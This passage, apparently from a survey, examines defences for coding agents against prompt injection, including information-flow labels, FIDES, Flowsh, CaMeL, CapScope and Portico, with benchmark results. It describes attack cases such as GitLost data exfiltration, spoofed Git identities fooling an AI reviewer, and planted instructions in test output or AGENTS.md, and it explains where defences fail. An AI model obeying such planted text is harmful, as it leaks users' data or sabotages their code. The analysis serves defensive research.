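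(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *i*₁ and *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco may read another, only Alex may read a summary of both.

Software outside the model then compares the labels with a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic policies. The integrity policy allows an action with serious consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

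The table applies these policies to the agent that reviews a stranger's pull request. It treats changing the code as a serious action and posting a comment as a release of data.

| What the agent has read | Combined label | Change the code | Post a public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's instructions | (trusted, everyone) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Instructions and the pull request | (untrusted, everyone) | Blocked | Allowed |
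| Instructions and a private file | (trusted, members) | Allowed | Blocked |
| All three | (untrusted, members) | Blocked | Blocked |

The decisions don't depend on whether the pull request contains an attack or whether the model fell for it. The last row matches GitLost. The labels make it possible to compare who may read the private file with who can read the comment, a check that was missing in GitLost.

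The third row may be too strict, because a maintainer might want the agent to publish something from a private file. A system can instead release data when either policy is satisfied. The agent could then publish private data on the maintainer's instructions alone, but not after reading a stranger's text.

Labels don't prevent a misleading review, because the second row allows the comment. But they mark the review as untrusted, so a second agent that read it couldn't merge the change without someone's approval.

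### Why restrictive labels spread

Once a model has read untrusted text, anything it writes afterwards may reflect that text, and the harness can't detect whether it does. The cautious solution is to give the whole context the combined label of everything in it and give the model's output the same label. The label can then only become more restrictive as the session continues.

Suppose that 5% of the items an agent reads are untrusted, and that it reads 40 items during a task. If the untrusted items are spread at random, the chance that the context is still trusted at the end is

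(1 − 0.05)⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

In the other 87% of sessions, the agent has lost the right to take serious actions, usually because of harmless text.

Costa and colleagues tested a basic agent running on GPT-4o in simulated workplaces, without any attacks. When they enforced policies with cautious labels, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of tasks in the messaging app Slack fell from 93.3% to 20%.

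More precise labels would block less work, but they are easier to get wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that labels each item in an agent's memory according to the passages that support it. The paper accepts that an attacker could write text that obscures where an item came from, so that the item gets too permissive a label. It considers one label for the whole session safer but impractical for interactive agents.

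Influence is also hard to define precisely. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) counts an attacker's text as influencing an action if the text ends up in the action's content or if the action would have been different without it. Researchers can investigate this after a run, but a harness has to decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect. If the harness bases that decision on an estimate of influence, its protection is only as reliable as the estimate.

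### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, tries to keep the context from becoming untrusted. It extends the dual-model pattern but hides less from the planning model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't change the context's label stays visible, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body.

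Suppose a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner requests the emails. FIDES hides their untrusted parts in variables.
2. The planner has a second model, which has no tools, check the hidden text for a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at that answer.
4. If it is yes, the second model extracts the meeting's details into another variable.
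5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without seeing what it contains.

The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, so a strict integrity policy would block the last step. FIDES therefore adds the type of answer to the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries only one bit, but reject untrusted free text. The one-bit limit applies to each answer, so a planner that makes 200 such queries may let in up to 200 bits. An attacker could also trick the second model into giving the wrong answer, which could cause the assistant to create a false event.

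Costa and colleagues prove that labels like these can guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that private data never passes directly to a place where the attacker can see it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a private security report and opens a public issue only if the report mentions a flaw. Even if the issue contains nothing from the report, an observer could infer from its existence that the report mentions a flaw. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid nearly all publicly visible actions after the agent has read private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

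Integrity labels can have a similar gap. A formal study, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), concludes that labels don't protect every plan if they follow data but not the decisions a program makes because of that data. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy, so its guarantees wouldn't cover a dishonest plug-in.

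### The evidence for FIDES comes from simulated office tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and combined these tasks with 36 attacks. The experiments didn't involve any coding agents. The next table shows the results with GPT-4o. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are averaged across the four environments.

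| Agent | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, policy enforced | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Hides all tool results | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

When policies were enforced, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the advantage grew to 16 points. But FIDES with GPT-4o still completed about 34 points fewer tasks than the basic agent without any protection, which completed 84.3%. Newer models would probably handle the variables better, since many of the failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary tool calls.

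The zeros are less impressive than they look. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark placed at least one attack in it, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. The result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not that anyone can label real data correctly. They also didn't count attacks that only changed what the agent wrote, without redirecting its actions or leaking private data. That is reasonable for a banking assistant, but a coding agent's main output is text, and an attacker may only want to make a small change to it. The version they tested also didn't enforce the restricted answer types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

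Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which coding agents do all the time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls such tasks a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data, because the dual-model pattern has no solution when the untrusted data specifies which actions are needed. FIDES can let the planner read the data, but then the context becomes untrusted and the restrictions apply again.

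Microsoft has nevertheless begun to put the method into products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for FIDES that users have to switch on. According to Microsoft, the support doesn't yet cover all of the agent's tools.

### Why the harness has to assign the labels

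A label is useful only if whoever wrote the text can't choose it. If a model decided how far to trust an issue by reading it, an attacker could write in the issue that a maintainer had approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant often accepted false claims like this. The harness should take labels from records the writer can't change, such as which account posted the text.

SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports a demonstration by Manifold Security in which a reviewer running on Claude accepted malicious code because the change appeared to come from a trusted developer. The reviewer treated the name and email address attached to the change in Git as proof of identity, even though the contributor supplies both.

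GitHub Agentic Workflows takes a safer approach. Software outside the model assigns an integrity level to each issue, comment and pull request, based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has accepted the content. GitHub lists four levels that a maintainer can set as the minimum:

- **Merged:** content that is already part of the project's main version.
- **Approved:** content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories.
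- **Unapproved:** content from outside contributors.
- **None:** content from anyone except blocked users.

A gateway removes anything below the minimum before the model sees it. This resembles the author filter in the GitInject tests, but it filters individual items instead of deciding whether the agent runs. The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", while private ones have no filter unless someone sets one.

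For agents that sort issues filed by the public, GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" setting, which lets in text from people the project has never vetted. Maintainers can also approve a single issue by adding a label. But they may approve text they haven't read, because agents receive some text that GitHub hides from people.

GitHub's system was also unfinished when GitHub Next described it. It recorded which data was private but didn't yet stop an agent from sending that data elsewhere, so it couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

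Other labels are cruder. The server that connects agents to GitHub can mark everything from public repositories as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. An agent working on an open-source project would have an untrusted context as soon as it opened its first file, even one a maintainer wrote. If an employee copied a customer's complaint into an issue in a private repository, the complaint would count as trusted.

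### What signatures and author names can prove

Programmers also use "provenance" to mean evidence of who supplied a piece of software. A harness can use this evidence to help choose a label, but it doesn't show that the contents are safe.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author name on a change | What the contributor entered | Who really wrote it |
| Valid signature | Someone with the key signed these contents | Whether that person had stolen the key, or meant harm |
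| Pinned version | The file is the one the user chose earlier | Whether that file was safe |
| Merged status | The project accepted the change | Whether the reviewer missed something |

False author names are hard to find afterwards. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025) describes research that examined 12.5 million changes on GitHub and found that GitHub records impersonation the same way it records ordinary collaboration, such as accepting someone's pull request.

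Signatures are much stronger evidence, but they also have weaknesses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone without the signing key can copy a signed change so that the copy has a different identifier but still counts as verified on GitHub. The files stay the same, so nobody can use this to insert different code. But a project that blocks a harmful change by its identifier may not block the copy.

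A stolen account or access token defeats most of these checks. The unauthorised version of Cline was released with the project's real publishing credentials, so checking the publisher would have revealed nothing wrong. GitHub Next acknowledges that its integrity levels have the same problem, since comments from an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account still count as "approved".

### Tracking information in a coding agent's command line

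The shell is a coding agent's most useful tool and also the hardest to label. The harness can inspect the recipient and message when an agent sends an email, but only one short command when the agent runs a project's tests.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, solve this by observing what a command does instead of predicting it. Flowsh, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere developed, handles each command as follows:

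1. It starts the command in a sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context.
2. It records every file that the command opens and every server that it contacts, including those used by any program the command starts.
3. Before a network request leaves, Flowsh checks whether the command's current label allows it. If not, it blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.
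4. It keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects them all together.
5. It attaches the final label to the command's output and to every file the command changed.

The label of a command is therefore

*ℓ*(command) = *ℓ*(context) ⊔ *ℓ*(files opened) ⊔ *ℓ*(servers contacted)

The labels stay with the files after the session ends, so an attacker can't remove them by getting the agent to save text and read it back the next day. Commands can't change the labels either, because Flowsh discards any labels they try to write.

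Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on two sets of tasks. The first, Terminal-Bench, has 89 difficult command-line tasks and no attacks. The second has 17 tasks that mix office and software work, such as fixing a GitHub issue, on imitation websites and services. The researchers wrote 19 attacks for the second set and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the planted text.

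In the table, the first three columns of figures come from Terminal-Bench, and the last comes from the imitation services.

| Protection | Completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed, nobody to ask | Successful attacks, nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Ordinary sandbox | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
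| Strict sandbox | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels without monitoring commands | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The last two rows show how much monitoring helps. Without it, the harness had to treat the output of every command as both untrusted and confidential, and with nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed only 21.3% of tasks. With Flowsh, it completed nearly three times as many.

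The comparison with an ordinary sandbox, which Kim and colleagues based on Claude Code's settings, is closer. With no human to ask, agents in the ordinary sandbox completed slightly more of Terminal-Bench than agents using Flowsh, and 76.5% of the mixed tasks against 58.8%. One of the attacks succeeded in the ordinary sandbox in all three runs. Some developers might reasonably accept that risk to get more tasks completed.

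Flowsh's clearest advantage is that it asks for fewer approvals, but this depends on how Kim and colleagues counted them. They added a request whenever a protection couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, so the figures of about ten per task are higher than a product with an ordinary sandbox would normally produce. They also simulated a perfect approver, who rejected every action that came from an attack and accepted all the others, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. People might do better with Flowsh, because in 39 of 45 attack runs the first request they would have seen was the attack itself, but Kim and colleagues say nobody has tested whether its prompts help people decide correctly.

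On the mixed tasks, with no approver to ask, Flowsh completed all 24 runs in which the data was either entirely trusted or entirely public. It completed only six of the 27 runs that needed both untrusted and confidential data, compared with 21 of 27 with the perfect approver.

### How much the starting labels matter

Before each Terminal-Bench task, Kim and colleagues labelled package registries and the task's files as trusted and public. This suits a benchmark without attacks, but in a real project, strangers may have written some of the files, and attackers sometimes publish harmful packages. If more of the files had started as untrusted, Flowsh would probably have needed more approvals.

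A wrong label can also remove the protection. In the CIPR benchmark, malicious test files tried to send out a secret. Flowsh's policy should block that request if the test file is labelled untrusted and the secret is labelled confidential, even if the model never read the malicious code. But if the harness has labelled the whole project as trusted, the policy lets the secret out, because it allows trusted code to send confidential data.

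Flowsh makes tasks moderately slower. Simple commands took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the sandbox that allows everything. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. Flowsh also stops every program when the command that started it ends, so an agent can't leave a test server running while it works on something else. This limit accounted for 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs in which approvals were available.

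*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on recorded work by coding agents. The paper reports that its label-based monitor stopped every attack in the runs it could fully trace and wrongly interrupted about 5% of harmless ones.

Sabotage remains difficult to prevent. An agent that couldn't edit the project after reading untrusted text would be nearly useless, so Kim and colleagues let it write anywhere in the project folder except to a few sensitive files, such as those that run code automatically. A planted instruction could therefore still lead the agent to add a flaw to the program. Flowsh would label the changed file as untrusted, but Git doesn't store such labels, so the label would be lost when the developer shared the change.

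## Can capabilities keep authority away from planted instructions?

Capabilities limit what an agent can do from the start, while provenance tracking restricts it after it has read a stranger's text. In an operating system, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. A program without a capability for a file can't use the file, even if it has the file's name.

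Most programmers already rely on something similar to capabilities. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a number that refers to an entry in a table inside the operating system. The entry records which file is open and what the program may do with it. The program can use the number but can't edit the table. A file name is ordinary text that anyone can type, so the operating system has to decide separately whose permissions apply to it.

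### Hardy's compiler, reworked

Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records because it used its own authority on a file name that a customer had supplied. With capabilities, the customer has to supply the authority too:

1. The customer opens a file for the debugging output, using the customer's own permissions, and receives a capability to write to it.
2. The customer runs the compiler and passes it this capability instead of a file name.
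3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the customer's capability. It writes its statistics through a separate capability for the file STAT, which the staff gave it.

The customer has no permission to write to BILL, so there is no capability to pass, and typing the name doesn't create one. STAT is safe for the same reason, although no access list could protect it. With capabilities, the rule is

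allow the operation if capability *c* includes the right to perform it

and the customer's *c* is never the compiler's. Tymshare itself developed an operating system based on capabilities, called GNOSIS.

This works because a programmer decided which capability each part of the compiler uses, and customers can't change that code. But planted text can influence which capability a language model uses. If a model holds one capability for commenting on a pull request and another for publishing a release, a stranger's text may lead it to use the second. Separating the capabilities is therefore not enough, and the model that reads the stranger's text must not hold any dangerous ones.

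### Smaller grants for agents

Coding agents usually start with far more authority than they need. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that programs should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Companies rarely applied the principle to single tasks because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for each new job, so they assigned permissions by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions while assigning the work. If an agent receives only the credentials its task needs, an attacker can't make it misuse any others.

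The agent might get a token that allows only one operation on one repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. GitHub issues a token for each pipeline job, which is a step in this direction, but the token isn't limited to one operation. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token with one that lists the permitted actions and resources. The service checks this list before it acts. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so the paper also tests a version tied to a private key. The service rejected that token when the sender didn't have the key.

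A smaller grant limits what a planted instruction can achieve, but some harm usually remains possible.

| Grant | Out of reach | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on one pull request for ten minutes | The code, and every other pull request | A false or misleading comment |
| Read one public repository | Private repositories | A wrong answer about the public one |
| Write to one directory | The rest of the computer | A flaw in any file in that directory |
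| Run the project's tests | Other commands | Whatever the test code does, unless a sandbox confines it |

Grants like these would have helped in two of the cases described earlier. In GitLost, the agent copied a file from a private repository. A token that covered only the public repository wouldn't have given it access to that file. In the Cline case, someone used a publishing token six days after Cline said it had revoked all such tokens. A token that expired within an hour would have been useless by then. But a short lifetime doesn't help if the agent obeys a planted instruction while its token is still valid.

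### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with checks on the data that moves through it. It repairs a weakness in the dual-model pattern, in which the quarantined model could supply an attacker's address as the recipient of an email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the last email:

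1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model without tools. The program asks for an email address, so a paragraph of instructions isn't a valid answer.
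4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the recipient. If the user already trusts that address, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes each policy as a Python function that checks a tool call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

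In CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", the capabilities are the tags attached to data. A tag on Bob's address is metadata about the address, much like an information-flow label, and a policy determines what to do with it. The tag doesn't permit anyone to send email, whereas an operating-system capability is itself the permission to use something.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

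The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark that Microsoft also used to test FIDES. Other researchers have since run CaMeL on it and found good security but substantial drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers all 97 tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and the table shows their results with GPT-5.2.

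| Rerun of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

These are adapted reruns with different models and settings, so they don't show what CaMeL's developers would achieve with it today. The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable because only the policies changed. Turning the policies on cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, the policies reduced successful attacks from four in 382 to none in 357, while completed tasks fell from 34 to 18.

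The fixed plan explains why so few attacks succeeded without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. A program that summarises recent payments, for example, has no step that sends money. Policies matter for the other 47, where the plan already contains a call that an attacker could redirect. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the plan might redirect such calls more often.

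Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, to recover some of the lost tasks. It first tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank, so it can correct errors before it reads any real data. The program can also mark particular data as trusted in advance, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

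### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that the data can still determine which planned branch the program takes. If a program pays any invoice that the quarantined model classifies as genuine, a forged invoice might trigger the payment.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is honest and the policies are correct. Even then, several permitted data transfers may together reveal something that no policy was meant to release, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's threat model excludes tasks that tell the agent to follow a document's instructions.

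CaMeL's tracking can also miss leaks, because it tags only the values that change, and a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. CaMeL also lacks the kind of mathematical proof that FIDES and Randori have for some of their properties, and its developers have called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

The protection may fail when one agent gives work to another, as many coding agents do. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies switched on. The first fetched a summary of job applicants from a database agent and included it in an instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, including a planted sentence from the database, and added a step that sent the data to an outsider. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the untrusted text was treated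 as trusted once it passed between agents. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

### A coding task that can be planned

CaMeL needs to know the possible steps before it reads anything untrusted. Some coding work meets this condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a date library to a particular version, run the tests, and open a pull request if they pass. A model could write the whole program from that request and a description of the tools:

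1. Change the library's version number in the project's list of packages.
2. Install the packages and run the tests in a sandbox.
3. If the tests pass, open a pull request with a standard title.
4. If they fail, tell the user.

An instruction planted in the library's release notes has no effect, because no step involves reading them. One planted in the test output can't add a fifth step either. Malicious code in the new version could still fake the test result and end up in a pull request, but it couldn't make the agent publish a release or open a private repository.

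*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that programs written in advance can handle the vast majority of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. The exceptions are tasks in which the agent must choose an action that nobody specified, based on something it finds along the way.

### A coding task that can't

Such exceptions are common in debugging. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to run the unit tests and fix the ones that fail. The first failure might come from a loop that runs one time too many, which a tiny edit can fix, or from two parts of the program interfering with each other's timing, which may require restructuring both. The agent can't know which until it reads the error message, and each repair may reveal a different failure.

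A plan could include branches for failures the model predicts, but the number of paths grows quickly. If there are ten reasonable next steps after each test run, and the repair takes four runs, the plan needs 10⁴ = 10,000 paths. The privileged model could avoid this by writing a loop that carries out whatever step the quarantined model chooses next, but that would give control to whoever wrote the error message. Garby and colleagues saw this happen in their reruns of CaMeL. When the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, and with the policies off, an attack succeeded.

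Permissions are just as hard to set in advance. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks why a service keeps crashing. The agent finds that the crash happens only on the live system and that it needs to read an error log there. It can't tell which files it must read or change next until it has read that log.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) observes that researchers have applied this kind of defence only where the possible actions are few and their effects are known beforehand. Nobody can list the effects of every command that a coding agent might run on the command line.

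### Results on tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo rarely tests this difficulty, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, and all of them require the agent to do so. Twenty involve managing GitHub repositories, and every task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow. The table shows results with GPT-4o for CaMeL and two more flexible systems. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions while the agent works, and DRIFT starts with a plan but has a checker that can accept departures from it.

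| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's perfect security is worthless here because the agent completed no tasks, which also made it hard to misuse. That result overstates the problem for ordinary work, though, since Li and colleagues deliberately included only tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it works. They also used ready-made tools instead of a command line, and the GitHub tasks are closer to administration than to fixing code. The flexible systems did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Progent completed 25.0% of tasks and DRIFT 36.7%, compared with 51.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues chose two older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, because newer ones have probably seen this style of attack in training.

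Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans and permissions. They suggest having a second model approve each change based only on a structured description of it, without seeing the text that prompted it. They accept that this offers no complete guarantee, and they haven't tested it. Such a model would be harder for an attacker to influence, but it would also lack evidence that might show why a change was needed.

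### CapScope gives each sub-agent its own permissions

Several 2026 designs leave the plan open and fix only the agent's authority. CapScope, by Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, does this for coding agents that divide their work among sub-agents:

1. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
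2. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit for the whole task and stores it where the agent can't change it.
3. When the main agent delegates a job, the harness gives the sub-agent only permissions that fall within the limit and that the job calls for.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it.

Suppose one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. If the test output contains an instruction to replace a security key in a source file, the sub-agent running the tests may try to obey, but it has no permission to write, and the one that can write hasn't read the output. These permissions resemble operating-system capabilities more than CaMeL's tags do, although the model still refers to files by name and the harness checks whether it has permission to use them.

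Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five small Python projects, each with one bug. They used five routes, including documentation, instruction files and test output, and ran each combination of project and route three times, for 75 runs per row.

| Authority | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
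| Same fixed rules for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Rules for this task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed rules blocked well-known dangers, such as reading password files, but the planted actions looked like normal project work. Rules written for the task helped somewhat, but they had to let some sub-agent edit the code. Because every sub-agent had the same rules, the one that read the planted text could edit the code too.

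CapScope blocked most of the planted actions the model attempted, but it didn't make the model harder to fool. The model attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness allowed it in three. In the earlier formula, *f* was about 45% and *s* about 9%. All three successes came through the instruction file AGENTS.md, which the main agent normally reads before it delegates. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how the main agent describes a job, and so which permissions the harness grants within the overall limit.

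The loss in completed repairs was small enough to be due to chance. Of CapScope's seven failures, two happened because the first model had left out a permission the repair needed. In another two, the sub-agent without write access found the right fix, but no agent passed it to the sub-agent that could apply it. In the last three, the agents had working code but ran out of time. CapScope was slow partly because agents kept retrying actions that the harness had blocked.

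These results come from one small model, Qwen3.5-flash, and five simple bugs. A large redesign would need more permissions, which would be harder to predict from file names. CapScope also doesn't keep secrets confidential, and a permitted test command can still run a stranger's code, so CapScope needs a sandbox as well.

### Portico takes permissions back

An agent may need access to a file for only ten minutes of a two-hour task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws such access as soon as it has served its purpose. A written contract for each task lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each grant. When the agent requests something the contract allows, Portico issues a handle for that file and that kind of access. The handle stops working when a listed event occurs, such as the tests passing.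 The agent can't extend it by claiming that the job isn't finished, because Portico ignores the model's statements about progress.

To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, Portico blocked all ten attempts, while the other version allowed all ten.

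Portico completed 161 of 185 runs of tasks that needed extra files partway through, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. When it couldn't request more access, it completed 21%. Portico recorded no forbidden actions, but the same contract determined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden. This result is therefore mainly evidence that Portico enforces its contracts, and little evidence about whether the contracts were right.

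### Who writes the policies?

All of these designs depend on someone deciding what a task requires. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that they can tire of approving exceptions. Willison finds this worrying because, after two decades of working on application security, he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long Portico's contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

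A single policy written by a vendor for everybody would often be wrong. Xiang and colleagues examine CaMeL's AgentDojo rule for sending money, which requires the recipient to come from the user. The rule blocks the payment if the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the recipient's details are in the email. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, the rule accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't check where the price came from, so a false price on a web page could inflate the payment.

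*Trident* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people write templates and a model chooses among them for each task. A template might allow one payment to a known supplier, with the supplier's name filled in later from the email. The model can lower the maximum payment if the user mentioned an amount, but it can't raise the maximum or write a new template. This suits payments, which have a few predictable parts. Coding tasks vary much more, so they would probably need many templates or very broad ones.

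Having a model derive the permissions from the request, as CapScope does, takes the least effort. But as Yang and colleagues point out, users typically describe a goal without fully stating which actions are allowed, so the model would have to guess the rest. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes deriving exact permissions from a written task, responds that granting authority and interpreting language are separate problems. They are, but even a perfectly enforced permission is little help if the model misunderstood the request. Surapani and colleagues add that someone could manipulate the request to obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

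### Will people grant too much?

Under Portico's narrowest setting, agents completed 21% of the tasks that needed extra files, compared with 97% under the fixed list of allowed tools. A developer with a deadline will probably choose the broader fixed list, just as many Claude Code users switched off its permission prompts. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge such systems by wrongful refusals, delays and extra work for users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

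Software can detect some unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) examines the permissions that a repository's instruction file requests for the agent. It runs a task with all of them, then removes one and runs the task again. If the agent still succeeds, it may not have needed that permission. The test takes about 44 seconds and costs $0.22 per instruction file, so it can be run whenever a file changes. But if either of two permissions would be enough, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary.

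### Permitted actions can still produce bad code

An agent that repairs a login system needs permission to change the login code, and an attacker can plant an instruction to add a flaw to the same file. Neither CapScope nor Portico would block that edit. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their figures don't reflect it because none of their planted actions was part of the repair. The 3 in 75 therefore measures how often an attacker gets the agent to do something outside its task. An attacker who wants the agent to do the task itself badly may succeed much more often.

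Some harmful actions also look like part of the job. Xiang and colleagues describe a bug report whose steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a program. A developer who asked the agent to investigate the report might want it to follow those steps, or might be horrified that it ran a stranger's code. People also make the mistake of running untrusted code when they follow instructions they find online.

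Small grants make the reviewer's job easier. If the agent could write to only one file, any planted flaw must be in that file, and the reviewer can read it closely instead of skimming forty. The reviewer still has to recognise the flaw, because a capability controls which file the agent can change but not whether the change is correct.
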